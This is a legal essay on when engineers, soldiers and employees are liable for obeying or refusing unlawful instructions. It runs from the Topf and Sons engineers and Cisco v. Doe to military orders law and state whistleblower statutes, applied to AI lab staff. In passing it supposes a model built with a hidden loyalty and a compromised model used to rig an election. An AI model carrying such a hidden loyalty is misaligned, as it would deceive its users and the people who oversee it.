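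Walther Dürrfeld, an engineer, managed the construction of IG Farben's plant at Auschwitz and was in charge on the site, where prisoners were worked to death. He was not on the company's managing board, but the tribunal sentenced him to eight years in prison, as long a sentence as anyone received in that trial, and acquitted several board members.

The engineers of Topf and Sons, a family firm in Erfurt, are a more difficult case. The firm built crematorium ovens for Auschwitz and other camps, and ventilation for the Auschwitz gas chambers. The American troops who first occupied the city questioned Kurt Prüfer, who was responsible for the ovens, and let him go. In March 1946 the Soviet authorities arrested Prüfer, the ventilation engineer Karl Schultze, the senior engineer Fritz Sander and the production manager Gustav Braun. Sander told his interrogators that he considered it his duty to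 use his knowledge to help Germany win the war, just as an engineer who designs aircraft would. He died in custody within weeks of his arrest. The other three received 25 years in labour camps in 1948, without a public trial. Prüfer died in captivity, and the Soviet Union released Schultze and Braun in 1955.

Ludwig Topf, one of the two brothers who owned the firm, killed himself in 1945. The other, Ernst-Wolfgang Topf, moved to West Germany and never went to prison for his part in the business. The employees were punished and the surviving owner was not, largely because they were living in different occupation zones. Confessions made in Soviet custody deserve caution, and a sentence passed in secret is poor legal precedent. But the confessions are not the only evidence of knowledge. In a surviving letter of March 1943, the firm discussed supplying the Auschwitz building office with detectors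 for traces of prussic acid in a crematorium.

Prüfer and Schultze had no control over the company, but they had designed equipment that made the killing easier, and they knew how the SS was using it. Drosihn, by contrast, had no part in supplying the gas. The Hadamar case is also evidence against any general immunity for junior staff, because one of the seven people convicted was a bookkeeper who had falsified the death records. An engineer who writes the training code for an unlawful system would be much more like Prüfer than Drosihn, even if her manager made every decision about its use.

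### Knowledge or purpose?

Lawyers now usually treat cases like these as aiding and abetting, which means helping somebody else commit a crime. They disagree about what state of mind the helper must have. Suppose an engineer adapts a face-recognition system for a foreign police force that she knows is torturing the dissidents it catches. She disapproves of the torture and only wants to keep her job. She may be guilty if knowledge is enough, but if the law requires purpose, the prosecution must show that she meant to help the torturers, and her disapproval could lead to her acquittal.

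The British court in Hamburg applied a knowledge standard. So did the Yugoslavia tribunal, which held from 1998 that a helper is guilty if the assistance has a substantial effect on the crime and the helper knows that it assists. In 2013 its appeals judges acquitted a Serbian general because his aid was not specifically directed at the crimes, but they abandoned that requirement the next year. The Rome Statute's main provision on helpers, Article 25(3)(c), is harder to satisfy because it covers assistance given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A neighbouring clause covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it, so an engineer who only wants her salary could still be liable under the Statute.

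In civil cases brought under international law, American courts have split on whether a defendant who helped commit an abuse must have intended to further it or only known that they were helping. The federal appeals court in New York required purpose in 2009, in a suit about an oil company's work in Sudan. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, accepted knowledge in 2023, in a suit against the network equipment maker Cisco. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Cisco case, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), but left out this question and took up only whether victims could sue helpers at all.

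### Cisco v. Doe

The plaintiffs were members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, and relatives of members who had disappeared. They sued in 2011, alleging that Cisco designed much of the Golden Shield, a surveillance system the Chinese authorities used to identify, arrest and torture believers. According to the complaint, Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build it, and Cisco won the work after promising in its marketing to serve the campaign against Falun Gong. The plaintiffs also alleged that Cisco engineers in San Jose then maintained and expanded the system for years. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

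On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. The Court held, six to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under that statute because that is Congress's job. The ruling ended the claims for aiding and abetting, regardless of what Cisco had known or intended.

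One plaintiff, a US citizen, also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Eight of the nine justices agreed that this law does not cover people who only assist in torture. It allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture, which can include whoever gives the order. Justice Sotomayor dissented on both points. She noted that Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting these abuses. The majority did not find otherwise, but decided that these victims had no right to bring such claims in an American court.

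The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) describes how much *Cisco* matters to multinational companies, which had faced expensive suits lasting years. The ruling matters less to an individual engineer, because victims seeking money in a civil case usually sue the company, which can pay. *Cisco* concerned only civil claims and did not change the ordinary criminal law on accomplices. The state can still prosecute a person under that law, and a conviction can lead to prison, whether or not anyone has a right to sue the employer.

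The Nuremberg prosecutors tried Krupp's managers, not the firm. People who sell surveillance technology can still face criminal charges. In 2021 French judges brought preliminary charges of complicity in torture against executives of Amesys, which had sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya.

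## Does a soldier today have a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders?

A soldier who receives a doubtful order may commit a crime by obeying it or by refusing it. American military law punishes disobedience and limits when obedience can excuse a crime, but it has no separate offence of obeying an unlawful order. Whether a soldier must refuse therefore depends mostly on whether carrying out the order would be a crime.

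### The American rules

The Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ) is the criminal code that Congress enacted for the armed forces. Under Article 90, a court-martial can punish anyone who wilfully disobeys a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. The maximum penalty is five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge in peacetime, and death in time of war. Article 92 covers other lawful orders and regulations, with a maximum of two years' confinement for breaking a general order and six months for most others. It also covers dereliction of duty, a culpable failure to do one's job. The disobedience offences in both articles apply only to lawful orders, so a soldier who disobeys an unlawful order has not committed them.

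The President issues the Manual for Courts-Martial, which explains these offences and sets the rules for trials. Under the Manual, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and "it is disobeyed at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not extend to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. So in an ordinary case, the accused has to show that the order was illegal.

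An order is lawful if the officer had authority to give it, it relates to military duty, and it does not conflict with the recipient's legal rights. "Military duty" broadly covers anything reasonably necessary for a mission or for morale and discipline. According to the handbook for military judges, a command is also illegal if it serves only a private end or is arbitrary and unreasonable. A soldier could therefore refuse a colonel's order to repaint a private house.

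Under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), a soldier who acted on orders has a defence to any offence unless he knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. The judge gave the jury the same test at Calley's trial. If a lieutenant told a corporal to beat a prisoner until he talked, and the corporal did it, prosecutors would charge the corporal with assault, not with obeying the order. He could reply that he had an order, and the prosecution would then have to prove that he knew it was unlawful or that any ordinary person would have known. It could do so easily, and the court-martial would convict him.

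As in the earlier trials, the corporal's duty to refuse comes from the law against the underlying crime. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, concludes more generally that the UCMJ contains no criminally enforceable duty to disobey unlawful orders, although the profession strongly expects soldiers to disobey them. A prosecutor might try to treat obedience to such an order as dereliction of duty, since regulations and military custom can create the duties that offense requires.

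Professional standards state the duty to refuse much more explicitly than the code does. Army doctrine, which Maurer quotes, tells soldiers that they "must disobey an unlawful or immoral order". The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. Enlisted soldiers swear to obey the President and their officers, but officers swear only to support the Constitution and do their duties well. Mark Hertling, a retired lieutenant general, argues that the officers' oath deliberately leaves out a promise to obey and that refusing an unlawful order is part of an officer's job.

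These statements can shape how soldiers behave, but they are an unreliable guide to criminal liability. Article 90 applies to officers and enlisted soldiers alike, whatever oath they took. A soldier who relies on the word "immoral" in the Army's doctrine could get into serious trouble, because under the Manual for Courts-Martial conscience does not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

### Who decides, and when?

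In 1995, Michael New was an American army medic stationed in Germany. His unit was about to join a United Nations force in Macedonia, and its commander ordered the soldiers to wear UN badges and caps. New thought the order was illegal, partly because he believed the deployment was illegal, and on 10 October he came to formation in his ordinary uniform. A court-martial convicted him under Article 92 and gave him a bad-conduct discharge.

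New wanted the jury of service members to decide whether the order was lawful. The trial judge instead ruled himself that the uniform order was lawful. He declined to consider whether the deployment was legal because that was a political question for the President and Congress. In *United States v. New* (2001), the highest military appeals court upheld both decisions. It held that lawfulness is a question of law for the judge, not an element of the offence for the jury. One judge, Eugene Sullivan, agreed with the result but thought the jury should have decided the question.

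Because of the ruling, a soldier thinking about refusing cannot hope that a sympathetic jury will share his view of the law. He normally cannot get a judge to rule on the order beforehand either, so he has to refuse first and find out at his own trial whether he was entitled to. If he objects to the war and not to the particular task, the judge may never rule on that objection.

There are four possible outcomes when a court later settles whether the order was lawful.

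| | The soldier obeys | The soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The order was lawful** | No offence. | Guilty of disobedience, ordinarily even if he honestly believed that the order was illegal. |
| **The order was unlawful** | Guilty of any crime he committed by obeying, unless he did not know that the order was unlawful and its illegality was not obvious. | Not guilty of disobedience, though he may not learn this until his court-martial. |

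The law therefore treats a soldier who wrongly refuses an order much more harshly than one who wrongly obeys, even if the refusal was a reasonable mistake. Suppose a drone operator's superiors order him to fire on a boat that they say is smuggling drugs, and he thinks it 70 per cent likely that the strike is illegal. If he fires and the strike was illegal, he has a good chance of avoiding conviction, since he did not know it was illegal and an ordinary person might not have known either. If he refuses, he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he has committed a crime. An operator who cared only about staying out of prison would fire. He would have a selfish reason to refuse only if the strike were so plainly illegal that he could not use the defence in Rule 916(d).

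Armies may want this, since they could hardly function if soldiers stopped to weigh every order. But it means that the threat of prosecution is a check on atrocities and does little to restrain a commander whose orders are illegal but not atrocious.

### German law and Major Pfaff

Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act of 1956 forbids a soldier to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. If he obeys anyway, he is guilty only if he recognised that he was committing a crime or if this was obvious from the circumstances he knew about. A German soldier who obeys a criminal order is therefore in much the same position as an American one, despite the express prohibition.

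The larger difference concerns soldiers who refuse. Under section 11, it is not disobedience to ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. Germany's military criminal code also protects a soldier who refuses an order because he mistakenly believes that obeying it would be a crime, if he was not to blame for the mistake. That would change the top right-hand outcome in the table above for many careful soldiers. They could still face disciplinary proceedings, but they would not be guilty of a crime if their mistake about the law was reasonable.

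Florian Pfaff, a major in the German army, won wider protection. In 2003 he was working on software for the army's administration and logistics. After the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, he asked whether the software might support the war, which he considered illegal. His superiors could not rule it out, so he refused to continue. A military disciplinary court demoted him to captain.

The Federal Administrative Court acquitted Pfaff in June 2005. It expressed serious doubts about the legality of the Iraq war and of Germany's support for it. But it based the acquittal on the freedom of conscience in Germany's constitution, not on a finding that writing the software was a crime. The court held that Pfaff had shown his objection was sincere and serious, and that the army should have offered him other work he could do in good conscience.

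Pfaff's case is the closest military parallel to the position of an AI lab engineer. He worked in an office, far from any fighting, on software with many harmless uses, and nobody could tell him exactly how the army would use it. An American officer in his place would probably have lost, since conscience is no defence and a judge would be unlikely to rule on the legality of the war. Even in Germany, though, the judgment gave Pfaff a right to refuse and did not impose a duty on anyone else, so a colleague who took over his work would have broken no law.

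### Is the law clear enough?

American lawyers disagree about whether a soldier can be expected to apply these rules. In 2020 the military law scholar Eugene Fidell wrote that the law was "probably as clear as it can be", given how varied military operations are and how many people may give orders. In his view, every military lawyer studies the precedents, and a soldier with serious doubts should ask one unless the order requires immediate action.

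Maurer, who received orders as a soldier and later advised on them as a lawyer, thinks this is too optimistic. Neither the UCMJ nor the Manual precisely defines an unlawful order. The Manual's account of individual orders covers the officer's authority, the military purpose and the recipient's rights, but barely mentions the rights of anyone the recipient is ordered to shoot. There are also few precedents on difficult cases because, as Osiel observed in his book on obedience, prosecutors tend to bring only the easiest cases, which involve obvious atrocities.

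Maurer suspects that soldiers are less likely to question an order when it comes from someone of high rank, when the task is routine, or when they trust that a superior has taken legal advice. He bases this on experience, since nobody has studied how soldiers who are not lawyers judge legality. If he is right, an illegal order from the President or the Secretary of Defense is among the hardest to recognise, because they hold the highest rank and soldiers will presume most strongly that lawyers have approved their orders.

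Fidell's answer also depends on military lawyers being free to give unwelcome advice. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying they would be "roadblocks". When Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, later tried to impeach Hegseth over the war with Iran, one of his accusations was that Hegseth had made troops carry out operations under a system of legal review that Hegseth had deliberately weakened (Ferguson, 2026, *Republican Representative Moves to Impeach Hegseth for “High Crimes”*).

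The American attacks on suspected drug boats show that an order's illegality can be clearer to some people in an operation than to others. By Maurer's count, the United States carried out at least 35 such strikes in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific in 2025. Most experts who commented thought them illegal. The law professor Claire Finkelstein called them murder, according to Gettys in *Botched Hegseth impeachment may have handed Democrats a sharper weapon*. But the administration maintained that it was in an armed conflict with the smugglers, and the Justice Department wrote a memo justifying the strikes. Maurer thinks that an ordinary drone operator might not see the illegality, even if a military lawyer should. A government can therefore make an order's illegality less obvious by obtaining a favourable legal opinion.

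The second missile fired in the first attack, on 2 September 2025, is much harder to defend. The first missile had left two survivors in the water. On 28 November CNN and the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board. Hegseth denied wrongdoing, and Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told members of Congress that he had received no such order. Defenders of the second strike said the men might still have recovered the drugs.

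Maurer thinks an order to kill the shipwrecked men would have been unlawful on its face because they plainly posed no threat, so Bradley should have disobeyed it if he received it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, and cites the *Llandovery Castle* case. The two strikes differ much as the two German submarine cases do. The lawfulness of the first strike depended on a legal claim that a war existed, but before the second, anyone watching the screen could see two men in the water.

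Maurer wants Congress to define an unlawful order in the UCMJ. His draft covers any order that directs a crime, breaks another law or treaty, violates the recipient's rights, exceeds the issuer's authority, conflicts with the Constitution, or is not clear and narrowly drawn for a valid military purpose. He would keep the inference that orders are lawful. He would also make it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give an unlawful order, or to knowingly pass one on, even if it came from a civilian such as the President, and would add "the duty to disobey unlawful orders" to the duties that Article 92 enforces.

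The offence of giving or passing on an unlawful order is the most persuasive of these proposals, because senior officers usually have more time and better access to lawyers than the people who carry out their orders. The new duty to disobey is riskier when combined with such a broad definition. The soldier who repaints his colonel's house commits no offence at present. Under Maurer's draft, the order would be unlawful because it has no valid military purpose, and a soldier who knew that could be guilty of dereliction for obeying it. A duty limited to orders to commit serious crimes would avoid this problem, but it would add little to soldiers' existing liability.

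### The "illegal orders" video and *Kelly v. Hegseth*

Ten days before the reports about the second strike, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence services posted a video telling people still serving that they "can refuse illegal orders", and then that they "must". President Trump called this seditious behaviour punishable by death. Other critics complained that the lawmakers had not identified any order they thought was illegal.

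The speakers were correct that service members "can" refuse unlawful orders, in the sense that refusing one is not disobedience under Article 90 or 92. Their claim that service members "must" refuse was correct for orders to commit crimes, but too broad for orders that are unlawful for other reasons. They acknowledged that refusing would be hard, but did not explain that a service member who misjudges an order's legality can go to prison.

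One of the six, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, is a retired Navy captain who draws a military pension. On 5 January 2026 Hegseth censured Kelly, accusing him of advising troops to refuse lawful orders, and began proceedings that could reduce his retired rank and pay. The censure relied on Articles 133 and 134 of the UCMJ, which cover conduct unbecoming an officer and conduct that harms good order and discipline, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?*. OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026) reports that the Justice Department also sought criminal charges over the video, but a grand jury declined to indict.

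Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the punishment. The government had argued that members of the armed forces have weaker rights to free speech because the military depends on obedience. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Parker v. Levy* (1974), when it upheld the conviction of an army doctor who told enlisted men to refuse to go to Vietnam. But that doctor was on active duty, and Leon wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that no court had ever extended the doctrine to retired service members, let alone to one sitting in Congress.

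A federal appeals court heard the government's appeal on 7 May. Goodlander, Crow and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for Amici Curiae*, presented the arguments of the five other lawmakers from the video, and the National Institute of Military Justice also filed a brief supporting Kelly. Kelly's lawyer, Benjamin Mizer, argued that the senator had only recited a basic principle of military law. Judge Nina Pillard seemed to agree, saying, "That is something that is taught at Annapolis to every cadet" (quoted in Cole (2026), *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*).

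Pillard and Judge Florence Pan appeared to favour Kelly, while Judge Karen Henderson appeared to favour the government. Pan thought the court could uphold Leon's ruling without deciding how much protection retired officers' speech has in general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. In mid-June 2026, Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026) still listed the argument as the latest development, with no ruling. Massie's articles of impeachment also accused Hegseth of suppressing Kelly's speech, but the House shelved them in November, according to Murray's *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on* (2026).

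The case concerns what a retired officer may say about unlawful orders, so even a complete victory for Kelly would neither clarify which orders a serving soldier should refuse nor protect one who misjudged an order. It would protect some of the people who explain the rule in public. Under *Parker v. Levy*, active-duty personnel who urge others to refuse still risk punishment.

### Who is subject to military law?

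Hegseth could invoke the UCMJ against Kelly because it covers retired members of the regular forces who receive military pay. It also covers everyone on active duty, and reservists while they are on duty or in training. Since 2006 it has also covered civilians who serve with or accompany American forces in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation, as defined by statute. In 2012 the highest military appeals court upheld the conviction of one such civilian, an interpreter for a contractor in Iraq. An engineer who builds software for the Army from an office in San Francisco is in none of these groups.

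In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201 that advises on technology. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military. All four joined part-time and kept their civilian careers.

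These officers' obligations depend on whether they are on reserve duty or working for their company. Suppose a general orders one of them, while he is on reserve duty, to help adapt an AI model for choosing targets. If the order is lawful, refusing it is an offence under Article 90. If it is unlawful but not obviously so, Rule 916(d) may protect him if he obeys. If his company's chief executive gives him the same instruction a week later, he can refuse without committing an offence, but if he complies and the work turns out to be criminal, he cannot plead superior orders.

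## May an AI lab employee refuse an instruction, and must they ever?

Once the reserve officer is back at his company, disobeying his boss is no longer an offence, but private law still requires him to obey. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that American courts often follow, treats employees as agents, meaning people who act on someone else's behalf and under their control. Under section 8.09, an agent must comply with "all lawful instructions" about the work. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has had a similar rule since 1937. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 2856* (2025), employees must substantially comply with their employer's directions unless doing so is impossible or unlawful, or would impose new and unreasonable burdens on them.

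An engineer who refuses a lawful instruction breaches a duty, much as a soldier does, but her employer will normally do no more than fire her. She can also end the duty by quitting at any time. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, an agent can give up the role whatever the two sides have agreed. If she had promised to stay for two years, she might owe damages for leaving early, but no court would order her to return to work. A soldier who left early could go to prison for desertion.

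An employee's duty to obey covers reckless instructions as long as they are lawful, so an employer can usually fire an engineer who refuses to release a barely tested model but does not resign. She has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction, but that alone does not stop the employer from firing her for refusing.

### What happens if she complies?

An employee, like a soldier, must sometimes refuse an instruction, in the sense that obeying would be a crime. Private employees have no equivalent of the soldier's defence in Rule 916(d), so an employee who commits a crime on a manager's instruction is guilty on the same terms as anyone else. Federal law also punishes a person who aids a crime as if she had committed it herself, provided she had the required state of mind.

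The manager's instruction can still matter as evidence of what the employee knew. An engineer who knowingly gives federal investigators false test results cannot use her manager's instruction as a defence. If her manager had given her the false figures and she passed them on in good faith, she would be innocent, but only because the crime requires her to know that they are false.

Whether an engineer must refuse to build a hidden loyalty into a model depends on what the lab does with the model. If the lab plans to sell it to customers while assuring them that it serves only them, the sale could be fraud, and an engineer who knew of the plan could be an accomplice. A crime is much harder to identify if the chief executive keeps the model inside the company and has not yet decided how to use it.

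Employees have more protection against the financial cost of obeying. An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Section 2802 of the California Labor Code also requires an employer to reimburse an employee for losses that result from obeying its directions, even unlawful ones, unless she believed at the time that they were unlawful. This is the closest thing in Californian employment law to a superior orders defence, and it is more generous than the military one because it depends on what the employee actually believed, not on whether the order was obviously unlawful. But it covers only financial losses and cannot keep her out of prison.

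### Does she have to report a colleague's crime?

An engineer who refuses an instruction may learn that a colleague did the work instead. American law generally does not require her to tell anyone, though two old federal offences come close to requiring it.

Misprision of felony (18 U.S.C. 4) applies to a person who knows of a federal felony, conceals it and does not report it to the authorities as soon as possible. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Courts have long held that the person must take some active step to hide the crime, not just stay silent. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California added that the defendant must have known the crime was a felony. The engineer would therefore not commit this offence by keeping quiet, but she might if she deleted the training logs or gave an auditor a clean copy of the model.

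Misprision of treason (18 U.S.C. 2382) requires people who owe allegiance to the United States to disclose any treason they know about to the President, a federal judge, or a state governor or judge. It carries up to seven years in prison. The offence again requires concealment as well as failure to disclose, so silence alone is probably not enough here either. The offence is also narrow because the Constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or giving its enemies aid and comfort. A chief executive who used a compromised model to rig an election would be attempting a power grab, but probably not waging war. If the President were behind the plot, the engineer would have to tell a judge or a governor.

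### Petermann and Tameny

For most of American history, an employer could fire someone for refusing to commit a crime. California's courts began to change this in 1959, in a case brought by Petermann, a business agent for a Teamsters local. He had received a subpoena to testify before a committee of the state legislature, and he alleged that the union's secretary-treasurer told him to lie to the committee. The day before the hearing, the secretary-treasurer told him that his work was highly satisfactory. Petermann testified truthfully, and the union fired him the next day.

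In *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959), the trial judge dismissed the case because the union could end Petermann's employment at will. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Perjury is a crime, and so is asking someone to commit it. The court accepted that the threat of prosecution would often be enough to deter both employer and employee, but thought that letting an employer make a job depend on committing perjury would seriously weaken the state's policy against it.

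The later case is closer to ordinary corporate life. Gordon Tameny worked for the oil company Arco for 15 years and managed its relations with independent petrol stations around Bakersfield. According to his complaint, Arco pressed him in the early 1970s to threaten and cajole the stations into keeping their prices at or below a level the company set, which would have broken antitrust law and a court order against Arco. He refused, and Arco fired him in 1975. Its personnel records listed incompetence as the reason.

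Arco conceded that firing someone for refusing to commit a crime was wrongful, but argued that Tameny could sue only for breach of contract. That would have left him with little, since contract damages cover mainly lost pay and an at-will employee has no contractual right to future pay. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980). The majority held that the law itself imposes the duty not to fire such an employee, whatever the contract provides, so he could sue for a tort (a civil wrong) and seek punitive damages. Justice Clark dissented because the legislature had made employment terminable at will, with a few listed exceptions, and he thought judges should not add another. Justice Manuel agreed with the result but would have based it on section 2856, reasoning that an employer with no power to give an unlawful direction should not be able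 to punish someone for ignoring it.

Both courts ruled before trial, so neither decided whether the employer had done what the employee alleged. The plaintiffs won only the chance to prove their allegations. The tort also requires that the firing violate a fundamental public policy found in a constitution or a statute, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Cabesuela v. Browning-Ferris Industries of California, Inc.* (1998). An engineer at an AI lab therefore cannot rely on a general sense that the public would want her to refuse.

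### A deckhand and a tugboat captain

Texas protects far fewer refusals. Michael Hauck was a deckhand whose employer, Sabine Pilot Service, told him to pump out the bilges every day. According to a notice on board, pumping them into the water was illegal. Hauck called the Coast Guard, which confirmed this, and then refused to do it. He said the company fired him for refusing, but the company said he had also refused to swab the deck and keep a radio watch.

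The Texas Supreme Court's *Sabine Pilot Service, Inc. v. Hauck* (1985) let Hauck go to trial and created what it called "a very narrow exception" to employment at will. The exception covers only refusals to do something that carries criminal penalties, and the employee must prove that the refusal was the sole reason for the dismissal. If a jury had believed that the company fired Hauck partly for refusing to pump the bilges and partly for refusing to swab the deck, he would have lost. Even one poor performance review could make it hard for an engineer to prove that a refusal was the sole reason.

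Even this much protection can depend on which body of law applies. In February 1987 the company BJ-Titan ordered a tugboat captain named Feemster to make an eighteen-hour trip. A federal safety law forbade one person to navigate for more than twelve hours in a day, which gave him a clearer legal basis for refusing than most people who refuse an instruction have. He refused and the company fired him. Graves reports in *Feemster v. BJ-Titan Services Co./Titan Services, Inc* that a federal appeals court gave him no remedy because he had sued under general maritime law, which does not recognise claims for retaliatory discharge.

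### What must a Californian employee prove?

California's legislature later added a statutory claim to the tort. It enacted section 1102.5 of the Labor Code in 1984 to protect people who reported lawbreaking to the government. In 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, it extended the section to people who refuse to take part in lawbreaking, according to the California Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). Subdivision (c) now forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule or regulation. It therefore covers many instructions that are unlawful but not criminal.

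However, the employee has to be right about the law. Patrick Nejadian supervised the approval of septic systems for Los Angeles County. After a wildfire destroyed homes in Tujunga Canyon, his superiors wanted to let owners rebuild with their old systems. He refused to approve some of the plans because he believed they violated "the Code". A jury found that the county had retaliated against him and awarded him almost $300,000.

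The California Court of Appeal reversed the verdict in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019). An employee who refuses must identify the specific activity and the specific law it would break, and the judge, not the jury, decides whether the activity would break that law. Nejadian had never shown which requirement his superiors wanted him to ignore. The plumbing code allowed some exceptions after fires, and the county's lawyers had approved the policy. So an employee in California refuses at her own risk, much as an American soldier does, though the penalty she faces is losing her job rather than imprisonment.

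If she gets past that stage, the rest of the law favours her. *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, requires her to prove only that her refusal was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer can then escape liability by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. Employers sometimes succeed, as in a case described by the law firm Proskauer. A county employee named Lampkin proved every element of a whistleblower claim but received nothing because the county had shown it would have acted the same way regardless. An appeal court then overturned the trial judge's award to him of $450,000 in legal fees and costs.

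Resigning in protest is also legally risky. The employee then has to prove that her employer made working conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have quit, and one objectionable instruction will rarely be enough.

California protects people who report a violation much more readily than people who refuse to take part in one. In December 2025 an appeal court considered a worker who had accused his employer of breaking the Equal Pay Act because colleagues doing similar work earned more. He was wrong, because that act covers only differences based on gender, race or ethnicity (Ettinger 2025, *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*). The court still let him sue, because the subdivision on reporting requires only reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken a law. He did need some legal basis for his suspicion and could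 not have relied on a law that does not exist (Manatt, *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*).

Because of this difference, an engineer who refuses an instruction should also tell her manager, preferably in writing, which law she thinks it would break. If she is mistaken about the law, her refusal has no protection under subdivision (c), but her statement may still be protected under subdivision (b). In the *Kolla's* case, a nightclub owner fired a bartender after she told him that he owed her wages for three shifts. The California Supreme Court held that her complaint was a protected disclosure even though the owner already knew about the unpaid wages. The lab would probably answer that it fired the engineer for leaving the work undone and would have done so even if she had said nothing.

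None of this helps much if the work is dangerous but lawful. The jury instruction excludes reports about policies that an employee considers merely unwise, wasteful or even gross misconduct, and a refusal has to concern an actual violation. California's workplace safety law protects an employee who complains in good faith about unsafe working conditions or practices, as the Ninth Circuit (2026) explained in a case against Boeing. Another section protects refusals to do hazardous work, but only when a violation of safety standards would put the employee or her fellow workers in real and apparent danger. That section could protect a technician who refuses to enter a server room with exposed live wiring, but not an engineer who refuses to release a model because it might help a stranger build a weapon. The engineer has a better argument if the release would also breach a safety framework that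 California's 2025 frontier AI law obliges the lab to follow, since she would then be refusing to violate a statute.

### New York's wider protection

Section 740 of the New York Labor Law protects an employee who objects to or refuses to participate in an activity that she reasonably believes breaks a law, rule or regulation, or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A dangerous activity qualifies even if it is legal. Until January 2022 she had to prove both an actual violation and a danger to the public. Now a reasonable belief in either is enough, so New York protects some mistaken refusals that California does not.

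The section applies to any employer with at least one employee, and it protects former employees and many independent contractors as well as current employees. An employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court may order the employer to give her the job back, pay her lost wages and legal costs, and pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It may also award punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously or wilfully. If her claim had no basis in law or fact, a judge can make her pay the employer's legal fees.

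Judges have read the words about danger narrowly. Nicole Cueto complained to a senior colleague in January 2024 that her manager had come to the office visibly ill and possibly contagious, and the company fired her two weeks later. Judge Paul Goetz of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, dismissed her claim in *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025) because the danger was too speculative. He distinguished an earlier case in which an employer had let an unmasked visitor into the workplace early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before vaccines were available. He also held that neither the company's own health policy nor official guidelines counted as a law, rule or regulation.

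Both parts of that ruling could cause trouble for AI lab staff. An engineer can point to a specific danger if her lab's tests show that a model gives real help with making a dangerous virus. But an engineer who refuses because she expects advanced AI to escape human control would have to persuade a judge that this was more than speculation. An engineer in New York who refuses to break her lab's voluntary safety policy has no claim on that ground alone. The table applies the three states' rules to some instructions a lab might give.

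| Instruction | California | Texas | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to federal investigators about a model's test results | Protected | Protected if the refusal was the sole reason for the dismissal | Protected |
| Release a model that tests show could help someone make a biological weapon, where no law forbids it | Mostly unprotected | Unprotected | Probably protected |
| Build a hidden loyalty into a model for sale | Protected if a judge agrees that it would break a specific law | Protected if it would be a crime and the refusal was the sole reason | Protected if she reasonably believes it is illegal |

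New York's rule is the best of the three for an engineer, but its wording on danger fits a biological weapon better than a hidden loyalty. A plan to seize power by corrupting government software threatens the constitution, and a judge might not regard that as a danger to public health or safety.

### Federal employees, lawyers and workers acting together

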